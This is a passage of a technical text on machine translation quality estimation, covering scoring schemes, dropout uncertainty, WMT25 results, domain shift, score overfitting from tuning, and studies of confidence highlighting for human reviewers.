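Direct assessment asks people to rate a translation from 0 to 100. In the scheme that Fomicheva and colleagues used, 0 to 10 means an incorrect translation, 30 to 50 one with major mistakes, and 90 to 100 a perfect one. Three professional translators rated each sentence independently. If their ratings spanned more than 30 points, a new rater's score replaced the one furthest from the rest, and this continued until the ratings converged. The researchers then adjusted each rater's scores for how strict and variable that person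 was, and averaged the results for each sentence. Even after this filtering, ratings of the same sentence differed by 11 to 14 points on average, depending on the language pair. An earlier study without the same filter reported about 25.

For English–German, the middle half of the ratings lay between 81 and 93, a range of 12 points. Two raters of the same sentence disagreed by slightly more than that on average, so much of the difference in ratings between German sentences may be noise, which no estimator can predict.

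The most recent targets are based on marked errors. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used two schemes. In MQM, annotators mark each faulty stretch of text, classify the error, and label it minor or major. A minor error generally deducts one point and a major one five. In ESA, annotators mark errors and their severity without classifying them, then set a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"). Reviewers can use marked errors to locate problems, which they can't do with a single score. But both schemes depend on how severe the annotator judges each error to be. In MQM, the translation with the missing "however" loses one point if the annotator thinks the error is minor, and five if the annotator thinks the contrast was the purpose of the sentence.

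### Hand-made features

The earliest estimators relied on hand-designed features. Specia, Cancedda and colleagues used 84. Some features come from inside the translation system, such as its own score for the sentence or the number of options it abandoned during its search. Others require only the source text and its translation, such as their lengths, how common the source words are, how probable the output is as a sentence in the target language, and whether numbers and punctuation match.

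The running example does well on the second kind, since ten Estonian words became eleven English ones and none of them is rare. Another sentence from Fomicheva and colleagues, "Tanganjikast püütakse niiluse ahvenat ja kapentat", is about fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika. The machine translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". Six words became nine, and two or three of the six are names that would seldom appear in a system's training data. Features like these would probably lower the estimate, but they would also lower it for a correct translation, because several of them measure how hard the source is to translate rather than how well the system translated it.

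Many of the features overlap, so the researchers used partial least squares, a regression method that first merges overlapping features into a few combined ones. Keeping only the most useful features made the predictions better and more stable. The predictions were typically off by 0.6 to 0.7 points on the 1–4 scale. An error of that size can turn a 2, a translation that needs substantial work, into a 3, one that needs a few touch-ups.

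Specia, Saunders and colleagues set a threshold on the predicted rating for translators who want to see only the useful outputs. They chose what share of the accepted translations should really deserve a 3 or a 4, say 90%, and then searched a set of rated translations for the threshold that achieved it, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did with images. On 800 test sentences per system, the share of accepted translations that were good stayed close to the chosen level. More of the good translations passed the threshold for the best of the three systems than for the other two.

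### The translation system's own probabilities

A neural translation system outputs its text one token at a time, as a neural recogniser does, so it too supplies a probability for each token. Fomicheva and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these probabilities. For a source sentence x and a translation of T tokens, the score is

TP = (1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x).

This score can rate a very bad translation as highly as a decent one. Human raters gave two of the Estonian–English translations 62 and 1 out of 100. Their log-probability scores were −0.50 and −0.48, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.61 and 0.62, so the worse translation scored slightly higher. The system had given common words, such as articles and prepositions, very high probabilities, which offset the low probabilities of the words that carried the meaning. The spread of token probabilities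 within each sentence did distinguish the two translations.

A more effective remedy uses dropout. Developers often switch off randomly chosen units of a network during training, so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them, and then run the finished network with every unit on. Fomicheva and colleagues left dropout on, at a rate of 30%, and rescored each translation 30 times, using a slightly different network each time. They then took the average as their score. A translation with strong support in the training data should stay probable when some units are off, while one whose original probability was high partly by chance should become less probable.

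They also used the damaged networks to produce new translations and measured how similar these were to one another. For the running example, one version added "however", another also changed "split" to "gap", and two were identical to the original output. For the fishing sentence, the versions included a "silver bullet and a candle" and a "silver greed and a carpenter".

The table gives the correlation of each score with the human ratings, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. For comparison, the last column gives the correlations for an estimator built on the pretrained language model BERT and trained on 7,000 rated translations per language pair.

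| Language pair | Raw probability | Average with dropout | Similarity of dropout translations | Trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.763 |
| Estonian–English | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 0.635 |
| Nepali–English | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.600 | 0.546 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.513 | 0.473 |
| English–Chinese | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.371 |
| English–German | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.172 | 0.273 |

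Averaging with dropout beat the raw probability for all six language pairs, and for four of them one of the dropout scores matched or beat the trained estimator without human ratings. The variance between runs did much worse (0.356 for Estonian) than the average because it ignores how probable the translation was. More than ten runs added little. Rescoring an existing translation takes less computation than generating new ones, but both need access to the network's internals, which customers of a commercial service seldom have. The figures for German are low partly because the raters' disagreements were as large as the differences between sentences.

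### When several translations are good

Fomicheva and colleagues were mainly worried that the probabilities would be too high. Translation also has a reason for them to be too low. Suppose that in the running example the system hesitates at four points and gives all the other words a probability of 0.95:

| Chosen word | Probability | Other good choices |
|---|---|---|
| Then | 0.40 | However (0.35), But (0.20) |
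| may | 0.50 | could (0.45) |
| split | 0.50 | gap (0.30), rift (0.15) |
| viewpoints | 0.40 | views (0.35), perspectives (0.20) |

The typical token probability is 0.72, and the whole sentence has a probability of 0.03. A speech recogniser with numbers like these would probably have misheard something. But if the four choices are independent, they give 54 good translations with a combined probability of 0.57. The system has little uncertainty about the meaning, but it divides its probability among different ways to express it, so its confidence appears lower when there are more of them. The word posterior probability doesn't solve this, because it estimates how likely a translation is to contain "split", and a good translation may well contain "gap" instead.

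One correction looks at each token and, if a few candidates are much more probable than the rest, gives the chosen word their combined probability. In the example, each of the four words then scores 0.95, as does the sentence. This assumes that the leading candidates are all acceptable. If they were "thread", "bullet" and "greed" in the fishing sentence, the correction would raise the score of a nonsensical translation. A safer method has to check whether the alternatives mean the same thing, as semantic entropy does for answers to questions about recordings. Comparing the dropout translations partly does this.

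Another approach is to retrain the translation system so that its probabilities track quality. Lavie and colleagues describe UvA-MT, a 2025 entry by Wu and Monz that did this with Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google, and then used the average token probability as its quality score. The method needed no human ratings, but in the 2025 evaluation its scores agreed less well with human judgments than those of most estimators trained on such ratings. Züfle and colleagues' entry, Polycand-2, instead keeps a trained estimator and also gives it two other systems' translations of the same text, so that it can score an unusual wording against the alternatives.

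### Large models trained on human ratings

Most trained estimators no longer use hand-made features. CometKiwi, one of the best reference-free estimators of 2022 and still a common baseline, starts from a network that has already learned to represent text in many languages. The network converts the source and the translation into lists of numbers, and a further layer turns these into a score. Training on direct assessments from earlier years then adjusts the whole network to bring its scores closer to the human ones. Given enough rated translations with omissions, the network can learn that a missing "however" matters without anyone specifying it, provided the raters noticed the omissions.

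MetricX-25 applies the same idea to a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Its developers trained it first on direct assessments adjusted for each rater, then on a mixture of raw assessments and MQM scores, with a label indicating which kind of score to predict. Other estimators use language models without training them to score translations. GEMBA-v2 prompts GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model, to assess the translation, and TASER prompts OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers.

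### Finding the worst tenth

A correlation with human ratings doesn't show how many bad translations an operator would find by using the score. Suppose people can check only the lowest-scoring 10% of sentences, and that scores and true quality both follow bell curves. The second column shows how many of the worst 10% of translations they would catch. The third shows how much they would have to check to catch 90% of those translations.

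| Correlation | Worst tenth caught by checking the lowest-scoring tenth | Share to check to catch nine-tenths of the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 29% |

Checking 10% of the sentences at random would catch 10% of the worst ones. For Estonian, dropout raised the correlation from 0.486 to 0.642. In 1,000 sentences, that would raise the number caught among the 100 worst from 32 to 42 for the same amount of checking, and 58 would still get through. For German, with a correlation of 0.259, the checkers would find about 20. Researchers in this field would consider a correlation of 0.6 good, but an operator who had to find nearly all the bad sentences still could not leave most of the text unread.

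Real ratings aren't bell-shaped, so the actual figures can be better or worse than a bell curve would imply. If a system either succeeds or fails completely, its failures may be easier to detect than the correlation suggests. If nearly all its translations are good, as in German, a few serious errors can be hard to pick out among many small differences in taste.

### The 2025 evaluation

Public competitions have tested estimators on shared data for years. In the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation's *Shared Task* (2012) on quality estimation, participants predicted the translation quality of individual sentences. In 2025 the workshop's successor, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), merged that competition with the one for measures that use a reference. The 2025 test covered 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each. The organisers chose difficult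 texts and longer, paragraph-like segments.

The first of its three main tasks was to predict quality scores, and 48 estimators took part. Lavie and colleagues compared them with people in two ways. At the level of segments, they took pairs of translations of the same source text and counted how often the estimator and the human agreed on which was better, or on a tie. At the level of systems, they measured how well the estimator ranked whole translation systems. The results are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

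| Estimator | Information used besides the translation | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | reference | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| TASER | source and reference | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| MetricX-25 | source and reference | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| GEMBA-v2 | source | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| MetricX-25 | source | 0.524 | 0.681 |
| TASER | source | 0.499 | 0.833 |
| Sentinel-cand | none | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | source | 0.489 | 0.849 |
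| CometKiwi | source | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| UvA-MT | source | 0.464 | 0.466 |

Two estimators ran both with and without a reference, and they give the clearest evidence of its value. For segments, the reference added 0.015 to MetricX-25's score and 0.050 to TASER's, and it added rather more to MetricX-25's when ranking systems. More surprisingly, YiSi-1 came first for segments and chrF came second (0.554). YiSi-1 compares the meanings of the words in the translation and the reference, with no training on human ratings, and chrF only counts the sequences of letters they share. Such methods had trailed trained estimators in recent years. Lavie and colleagues suggest that the harder texts, longer segments and wider range of languages may be responsible, but they leave the question open.

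A reference translation helps only if it is good. In three language pairs, people ranked the reference in the middle of the translation systems. YiSi-1, chrF and three similar measures had an accuracy at ranking systems 0.14 to 0.16 lower there than in the five pairs where people ranked the reference first. Several estimators that don't use references did better in those three pairs.

Sentinel-cand, a control that the organisers gave only the translation and not the source, did slightly better than CometKiwi on both measures. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on CometKiwi, because Sentinel-cand has no way to detect a missing "however". Much of what CometKiwi detects may therefore be awkward English or German rather than changes in meaning, and modern translation systems produce awkward phrasing less often.

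General-purpose language models ranked translation systems very well but did badly on individual segments. Claude 4, for example, scored 0.833 on systems and 0.352 on segments. This is probably partly because the models give many translations the same round number, and a tie counts as a mistake whenever the human rater preferred one translation. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

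Some translation systems are trained to maximise a particular estimator's score, and that estimator then overrates them. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems most likely to have been trained this way, the figure for ranking systems rose from 0.526 to 0.551 for CometKiwi and from 0.709 to 0.770 for a related model that uses references. They warn developers not to evaluate a system with any measure used in its training.

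The second task was to mark the errors in the text, which every team did with a large language model. The systems had trouble finding errors without also marking correct text, their results varied widely between languages, and they were still much less accurate than human annotators. The third task was to correct a translation with as few changes as possible, given information about its quality. Automatic correction could raise the measured quality, but often by moving away from the human translators' wording.

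### Catastrophic translations

The segment results are of little help in deciding which sentences to send to a reviewer, because they compare translations of the same text, whereas an operator has one translation of each of many texts. In a separate analysis closer to the operator's problem, Lavie and colleagues tested how well each estimator found translations that a person had rated below 10 out of 100. They used F1, as Jasiński and colleagues did for hallucinations. They ran the same test on a second human annotator and on a control that sees only the source.

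| English into | Second human | GPT-4.1 | CometKiwi | Source only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 55% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 39% | 58% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 41% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 14% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 15% | 13% | 13% |

The estimators used the best possible threshold for each language, chosen on the test data itself, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results. The Arabic figures also overstate how well the estimators work. If about six in ten translations were catastrophic, flagging every translation would give an F1 of 76%, which is also what the source-only control scored.

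In the first three languages, many of the failures were translations into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The estimators often missed these errors, which a person spots immediately. In Estonian and Russian, the second human did little or no better than the machines. People disagree about which translations in those two languages are catastrophic, so there is no firm standard for improving an estimator. In that case, an operator would do better to define more narrowly which errors must not get through, such as a wrong dose or a lost negation, than to look for a better general score.

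### Passing a translation without a check

WMT26 (2026), the next round of the competition, was due to end with a conference in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. Its task page, whose latest announcement dates from 29 July, gives the design but no results. Besides error marking and score prediction, the round has a new task of deciding whether a segment is free of errors and can go out without further human work, which is the decision an operator has to make.

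The organisers rank the entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions no better than chance. The coefficient doesn't account for the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose 500 of 1,000 segments have no errors. One estimator passes 400 good segments and 100 faulty ones, which gives it a coefficient of 0.60. A more cautious estimator passes only 250 good segments but just 15 faulty ones, and its coefficient is 0.53. If an error that gets through costs 50 and a check costs 2, as in the earlier examples, the first estimator costs the operator 6,000 and the second 2,220. The top-ranked entry may therefore be the wrong choice for a publisher of package leaflets, who would need to see how many faulty segments each entry passed.

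## Translation quality scores on unfamiliar text

A publisher of package leaflets will seldom find an estimator trained on them. Developers train most estimators on human ratings from the WMT competitions, which use the same kinds of text, such as news, year after year. The publisher's text may differ from these in subject or language. The translation system may differ from those whose output was rated, particularly if its developers have tuned it to get high scores from the estimator. Researchers have studied all three changes, but they have mostly tested whether the scores still rank translations correctly, and seldom whether a given score still indicates the same quality.

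### Fluent sentences about something else

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system on medical documents and tested it on computing texts, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. A system trained this way translated a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

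To find out how common this was, Müller judged 100 sentences from each field without knowing whether a neural system, an older statistical system or a person had translated them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the source:

| Translator | Medical text | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 2% | 2% |
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |

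The human translations also got 2%, so the neural system's 2% on medical text may be just noise in the judgments. Its 35% on other text is far above that level. A neural translation system is in effect a language model that also receives a numerical representation of the source sentence. If that representation is unlike anything in the training data, the system can ignore it and produce a probable medical sentence. The statistical system had an explicit mechanism for covering the whole source sentence. Its translations of unfamiliar text were clumsier but kept more of the meaning. On the Koran, only 2% of its translations were fluent, compared with 36% of the neural system's.

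Clumsy errors are easier for an estimator to detect than fluent ones. Hand-made features, such as how probable the output is as an English sentence, would have flagged many of the statistical system's failures, but the sentence about renal impairment is good English. More recent estimators have the same weakness. For the 2025 competition, researchers contributed test sets designed to expose estimators' faults, and Lavie and colleagues list fluent text unrelated to the source among the outputs that estimators still score wrongly.

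Few companies would use a purely medical system for subtitles, so 35% is an extreme figure. For some languages, though, only narrow training data exists. Müller and colleagues also trained a system for Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers, on laws and press releases. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. The system scored 52.5 on legal text and 18.9 on blog posts. Their most successful remedy was to train the German–English system to produce translations from which it could reconstruct the source. This reduced hallucinations in the unfamiliar fields only from 35% to 29%.

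This study did not test confidence scores, so it measured neither discrimination nor calibration. But when the error rate rises this much, a threshold can become too lenient even if the estimator separates good translations from bad as well as before. Suppose an estimator catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of other translations. Out of 1,000 sentences in the familiar field, 20 are hallucinations. Four of these get through along with 882 other translations, so hallucinations make up about 0.5% of what the operator publishes unchecked. In the unfamiliar fields, 350 are hallucinations, and 70 get through along with 585 other translations, which raises the share to about 11%.

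### A lower average does not make a threshold

Fomicheva and colleagues tested whether their Estonian–English translation system's own confidence fell on unfamiliar text. They compared sentences from the same collections as the training data with the 500 Wikipedia segments furthest from that data, measuring distance with the numbers the encoder computes for each sentence.

| Average score | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
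|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.440 | −0.445 |
| Log-probability with dropout | −0.592 | −0.685 |

The ordinary score hardly changed, with its two averages corresponding to typical token probabilities of 0.644 and 0.641. With dropout, the typical probability fell from 0.55 to 0.50, and a statistical test found that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Fomicheva and colleagues conclude that dropout can make quality estimation more robust on unfamiliar text.

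That may be true, but a statistically significant gap between two averages is weak evidence for it, because a threshold has to work on single sentences. Suppose the dropout scores in both samples follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.3. A threshold that sends 10% of the familiar sentences to a person would send only 17% of the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen familiar sentence would score higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 500 sentences in each sample, a gap that lowered this figure to 55% would still be statistically significant, and with larger samples an even smaller gap would be.

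Even a clean separation would not solve the operator's problem, because it would show which sentences are unfamiliar rather than which translations are wrong. The comparison used no human ratings, so it too measured neither discrimination nor calibration. Without ratings, we can't tell whether a fall from 0.55 to 0.50 is appropriate, since it would be about right if the translations were slightly worse but far too small if a third of them were hallucinations.

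The same work has better evidence on discrimination. The Estonian sentences that people rated came from Wikipedia, while the translation systems were trained on other public collections, such as web pages and European Parliament proceedings. Dropout's advantage in ranking those sentences therefore held on text somewhat different from the training data.

### Trained estimators on medical abstracts

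In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected the human ratings that such a test needs. They took biomedical abstracts that 21 systems had translated, in 11 language directions, and paid for new reference translations. Linguists with experience of medical texts then marked the errors in the systems' translations under the MQM scheme, producing about 25,000 ratings. The researchers used these ratings to test estimators and reference-based measures, and compared the results with those on the 2022 WMT data, which covers news, online shopping, social media and conversations.

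Their yardstick was Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of pairs of translations that a measure puts in the same order as the human raters, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Trained on human ratings? | Uses a reference? | WMT text | Medical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | yes | yes | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| COMET-QE | yes | no | 0.294 | 0.205 |
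| GEMBA | no (prompted language model) | no | 0.222 | 0.173 |
| BERTScore | no | yes | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| chrF | no | yes | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| Prism-src | no | no | 0.121 | 0.267 |

COMET-QE, a relative of CometKiwi, ranked about 65% of pairs of translations correctly on WMT text and 60% on medical text. Prism-src, which scores a translation by its probability under a separate translation model, did better on medical text than on WMT text. A medical publisher without reference translations would have done better with Prism-src, even though COMET-QE scored far higher on WMT text.

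The two columns are not strictly comparable, because τ also depends on how much the translations in a test set differ in quality. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each score's lead over the average of three simple string-matching measures. COMET-QE's lead fell from 0.152 to 0.037 on medical text. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison assumes string matching works equally well on every subject. That is doubtful here, because translators had checked and corrected the medical references, which probably helped the string-matching measures. But better references can't explain why Prism-src gained on medical text while COMET-QE lost, because neither score uses references.

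These results concern discrimination. Zouhar and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their error counts suggest how it could fail. In the medical data, 72% of segments had no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT data. But the medical errors were more serious, with faulty segments losing 7.6 points on average, compared with 4.1 in the WMT data. Multiplying the share of faulty segments by the average deduction gives nearly the same loss per segment, 2.1 points for the medical text and 2.3 for the WMT text. An estimator that predicted an average loss of 2.2 points on both would seem well calibrated, but its scores would not show the difference that matters to the publisher, between many small errors and a few dangerous ones.

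### Adapting the estimator

To find the cause, Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET in several ways for three of the language directions. COMET was weak at scoring medical text from the start, and did not lose the ability through more training on WMT ratings. Training the underlying language model on more medical text did not help COMET, although it improved BERTScore, which uses the same model. The weakness seems to come from the human ratings, which were all for text on other subjects.

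Adding 1,000 medical ratings raised COMET's τ on medical text from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. The share of pairs in the right order rose only from about 64% to 66%, although Zouhar and colleagues call the improvement dramatic. The first thousand ratings supplied more than half of that gain. The linguists were paid $27.50 to $37.50 an hour, so if one rating takes two minutes, 1,000 of them cost roughly $900 to $1,250, which a publisher could easily afford.

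It might be wiser to spend some of that money on the threshold. The publisher could keep a few hundred of the ratings out of training and use them to recalibrate the score. Ranking two more pairs in a hundred correctly will rarely matter as much as finding out that a threshold lets through ten times as many errors as expected.

Developers who cannot pay for ratings can generate synthetic ones. They machine-translate texts from the new field that already have human translations, then score the output against the human versions. Zouhar and colleagues credit Sharami and colleagues (2023) with drawing attention to the problem of adapting estimators to new fields. Sharami and colleagues proposed combining synthetic scores with curriculum learning, which presents training examples in a planned order, for instance general text before specialised text. *Toward domain-specific machine translation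 and quality estimation systems* (2026), a thesis, covers specialising both the translation system and the estimator. Synthetic scores penalise good translations with unusual wording, as did the automatic labels that Quirk tested in 2004.

### Results language by language

Averages over many languages, such as those for the 2025 competition, can hide complete failures in single languages. The next table gives some of Lavie and colleagues' single-language results. The first two columns of figures show how well CometKiwi and GPT-4.1 ranked whole translation systems. The last two show how often CometKiwi, and a control that sees only the source text, agreed with a person about which of two translations of the same segment was better.

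| English into | Systems: CometKiwi | Systems: GPT-4.1 | Segments: CometKiwi | Segments: source only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.761 | 0.929 | 0.651 | 0.131 |
| Serbian | 0.736 | 0.888 | 0.554 | 0.165 |
| Korean | 0.507 | 0.877 | 0.459 | 0.460 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.473 | 0.777 | 0.468 | 0.141 |
| Japanese | 0.470 | 0.761 | 0.466 | 0.157 |
| Maasai | 0.422 | 0.610 | 0.489 | 0.493 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.140 | 0.868 | 0.369 | 0.370 |

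An estimator that ranked systems at random would get about 0.5 in the first two columns. On segments, the source-only control gives every translation of a text the same score, so it is right only when the person rated the two translations equally, and its figure is roughly the share of these ties. CometKiwi scored far above that share in Icelandic, but in Korean, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic it did no better than calling every pair a tie, so it gave no useful information about which translation was better.

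CometKiwi scored 0.140 for Egyptian Arabic, much worse than chance, so it ranked the systems largely in reverse. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and people gave those translations very low ratings. CometKiwi's input doesn't specify which dialect the customer ordered, so it probably scored good standard Arabic as a good translation. The prompt for GPT-4.1 named the target language, but that can't fully explain why GPT-4.1 did better, because the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got the same prompt and scored only 0.202. An operator can easily avoid some of these failures by checking the language and script of each translation before running the estimator. For example, telling Latin from Cyrillic letters in Serbian requires no machine learning.

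For Maasai, CometKiwi scored 0.422 at ranking systems against the first annotator's ratings and 0.549 against the second's, so its ranking is hard to distinguish from chance. Annotators often marked an entire segment as an error, in many cases because the text was hallucinated. If nearly every translation is wrong, the operator does not need a score for each one and should send all text in that language to human translators.

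The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how well an estimator will work in it. Icelandic has only a few hundred thousand speakers, yet CometKiwi ranked translation systems far more accurately in Icelandic than in Japanese or Russian (0.448). Operators therefore have to test the estimator in each language they use.

The competition's main measures depend only on rankings, so these results also concern discrimination. On calibration, Lavie and colleagues point to earlier findings that trained estimators tend to follow the pattern of their training data. The estimators are likely to give lower scores to translations into languages with little data, and their scores there vary more. If an operator used one threshold for all languages, a good Bhojpuri translation would be more likely to go to a reviewer than an equally good Czech one. The operator needs a separate threshold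 or recalibration for each language, as with Williams and Renals's clean and noisy broadcasts.

### When the score becomes the target

Some translation systems generate several candidate translations of each sentence and output the one with the highest score from a quality estimator. Others are trained with the estimator's score as a reward. Both methods can improve translations, but they also make the score less trustworthy.

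Suppose the candidates for a sentence vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. The estimator's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points, are unrelated to quality and average zero. The candidate with the highest score will tend to be a good one, but it will also tend to be one that the estimator overrates. If both quantities follow bell curves, the averages are as follows:

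| Candidates per sentence | Gain in score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.5 |

Only half of the apparent gain is real. An operator who tested this estimator on ordinary translations would find its scores right on average. With 100 candidates, its scores are almost 9 points too high, even though the estimator and the text are the same.

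Choosing by score improves the translations in this example, but it can make them worse if the estimator gives high scores to some bad translations. Suppose one candidate in 100 is a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, and the estimator always scores such sentences highest. The system then outputs an unrelated sentence whenever the candidates include one. This happens for 1% of source sentences with one candidate, about 10% with 10 candidates, and 63% with 100.

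The organisers of the 2025 translation competition acknowledged this problem when they published an automatic ranking ahead of the human one that was to replace it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the automatic ranking may favour systems that choose among candidate translations by estimated quality. It may also favour systems that use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the others according to an automatic measure. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full competition had 60 systems and that people evaluated translations for half of its 30 language pairs.

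Automatic scores also helped decide which systems' output human annotators would see. According to Lavie and colleagues, the scores flagged no major problem with the systems that wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, so this filter let them through.

The best measure of the effect of tuning comes from the comparison in which Lavie and colleagues left out the translation systems that were likely to have tuned themselves on automatic scores. They kept mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. These figures show how well several measures agreed with people about the ranking of systems:

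| Measure | All systems | Without likely tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-cand (sees only the translation) | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| MetricX-25, without reference | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| Polycand-2 | 0.626 | 0.687 |
| TASER, without reference | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

BLEU and GPT-4.1 did not improve when systems were left out, so the other measures probably did not improve just because the ranking became easier. Sentinel-cand improved the most, even though it is a control that nobody would tune a system to score well on. Presumably the tuned systems had learned to produce the kind of text that usually gets high ratings, regardless of the source. This would distort the scores of any estimator trained on similar ratings, not only the one the developers used.

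An operator can't solve this problem by choosing candidate translations with one estimator and applying the handover threshold to scores from a closely related one. A general-purpose language model may be a safer second check for now, but it would probably lose that advantage if developers began tuning their systems on its scores.

The comparison shows that the scores become worse at distinguishing between systems. Lavie and colleagues also did something closer to calibration, but for differences between systems rather than single translations. They pooled 14 language pairs and estimated how large a score gap has to be before people are likely to confirm it. With CometKiwi, a gap of 0.0046 between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant by CometKiwi's own scores. The gap has to be 0.048, about ten times as large, for 80% confidence that human ratings would also show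 a significant difference. For BLEU, the two figures are 0.87 and 3.0.

A new version of a translation system that scores 0.01 higher on CometKiwi may be no better in any way a reader would notice. If the new version also uses CometKiwi to choose its output, a higher score is expected even if the translations are no better. The operator then has to recheck the threshold against human ratings of the new version's output, because ratings of the old version's output do not cover the errors that choosing by CometKiwi favours.

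## What translators and doctors did with the scores

A publisher who has found a suitable threshold still depends on how reviewers respond to the warnings. They may ignore a correct warning or stop checking text that has none. Even an accurate score adds nothing if they would have found the same errors without it. Researchers have therefore tested scores on people at work, including translators, physicians and people dictating text. Most of the benefits they found were small.

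### Missed errors and false alarms

Take a batch of 1,000 translated sentences, 50 of which contain a serious error. An estimator flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 40 | 10 |
| No serious error | 95 | 855 |

Reviewers may trust the 865 unflagged sentences, which still contain 10 serious errors. They may also waste effort on the 95 false alarms, which make up 70% of the flags.

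A reviewer who reads only the flagged sentences reads 135 instead of 1,000. If each check costs 2 and each missed error costs 50, as in the earlier examples, the total is 135 × 2 + 10 × 50 = 770, compared with 2,000 for reading everything. Skipping the unflagged sentences is therefore reasonable here, provided the reviewer catches every error in the flagged ones. Reading everything becomes cheaper once a missed error costs more than 173.

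The false alarms cost only 190 in reading time, but they may do more harm if a reviewer who finds that seven flags in ten are wrong starts to skim them. Overlooking a quarter of the true flags would let through another 10 errors, as many as the estimator missed. A better translation system worsens the problem because false alarms make up a larger share of flags when errors are rarer, as with Whisper's hallucinations.

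### Underlined words in dictated text

*Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?* (Endo, Ward and Terada, 2002) proposed a text editor that highlights doubtful words and lets the user jump from one to the next. Simple experiments suggested this could be valuable. *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) looked separately at errors with and without a highlight. Sixteen people each dictated 40 short passages of news text and then clicked on every error they could find. The recogniser got 8.5% of the words wrong. For half the passages, the program underlined in red words with a low posterior probability in the confusion network and marked gaps where a word might be missing.

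| Share of errors that people found | Without underlining | With underlining |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 81% | 84% |
| Errors with a score of 0.9 or less (visibly underlined) | 81% | 92% |
| Errors with a score above 0.9 (no visible underline) | 82% | 71% |

Underlining made little difference to how many errors people found overall, and they took slightly longer with it (9.7 seconds per passage, compared with 9.0). Neither difference was statistically significant. People found significantly more of the underlined errors but fewer of the others, and Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that participants had stopped checking words without an underline. With only 16 participants, the drop in other errors found could be chance (p = 0.085), but it was as large as the gain on underlined errors, so the total hardly changed.

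If the reviewers of the 1,000 sentences behaved the same way, they would miss about nine of the 50 serious errors without flags and about six with them. An estimator that flagged only half the errors would not help, because for every extra flagged error the reviewers caught, they would miss an extra unflagged one.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested the confidence scores of nine current speech recognisers. Even with the best threshold for each recording, the scores flagged only 36% to 64% of the errors, and only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong.

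Thirty-six native German speakers then corrected three-minute transcripts from Whisper while the recording played. They removed 47% of the errors without any marking, 48% when the program marked about 4% of the words, and 45% when it marked 13% to 21%. With light marking, the odds that people would change an error were 2.6 times as high if the program had marked it. With heavy marking, the difference was not significant, perhaps because people had learned to ignore the marks. They couldn't replay the audio, and marking might be more useful to someone who has time to listen to a doubtful word again.

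### Green and red labels for translators

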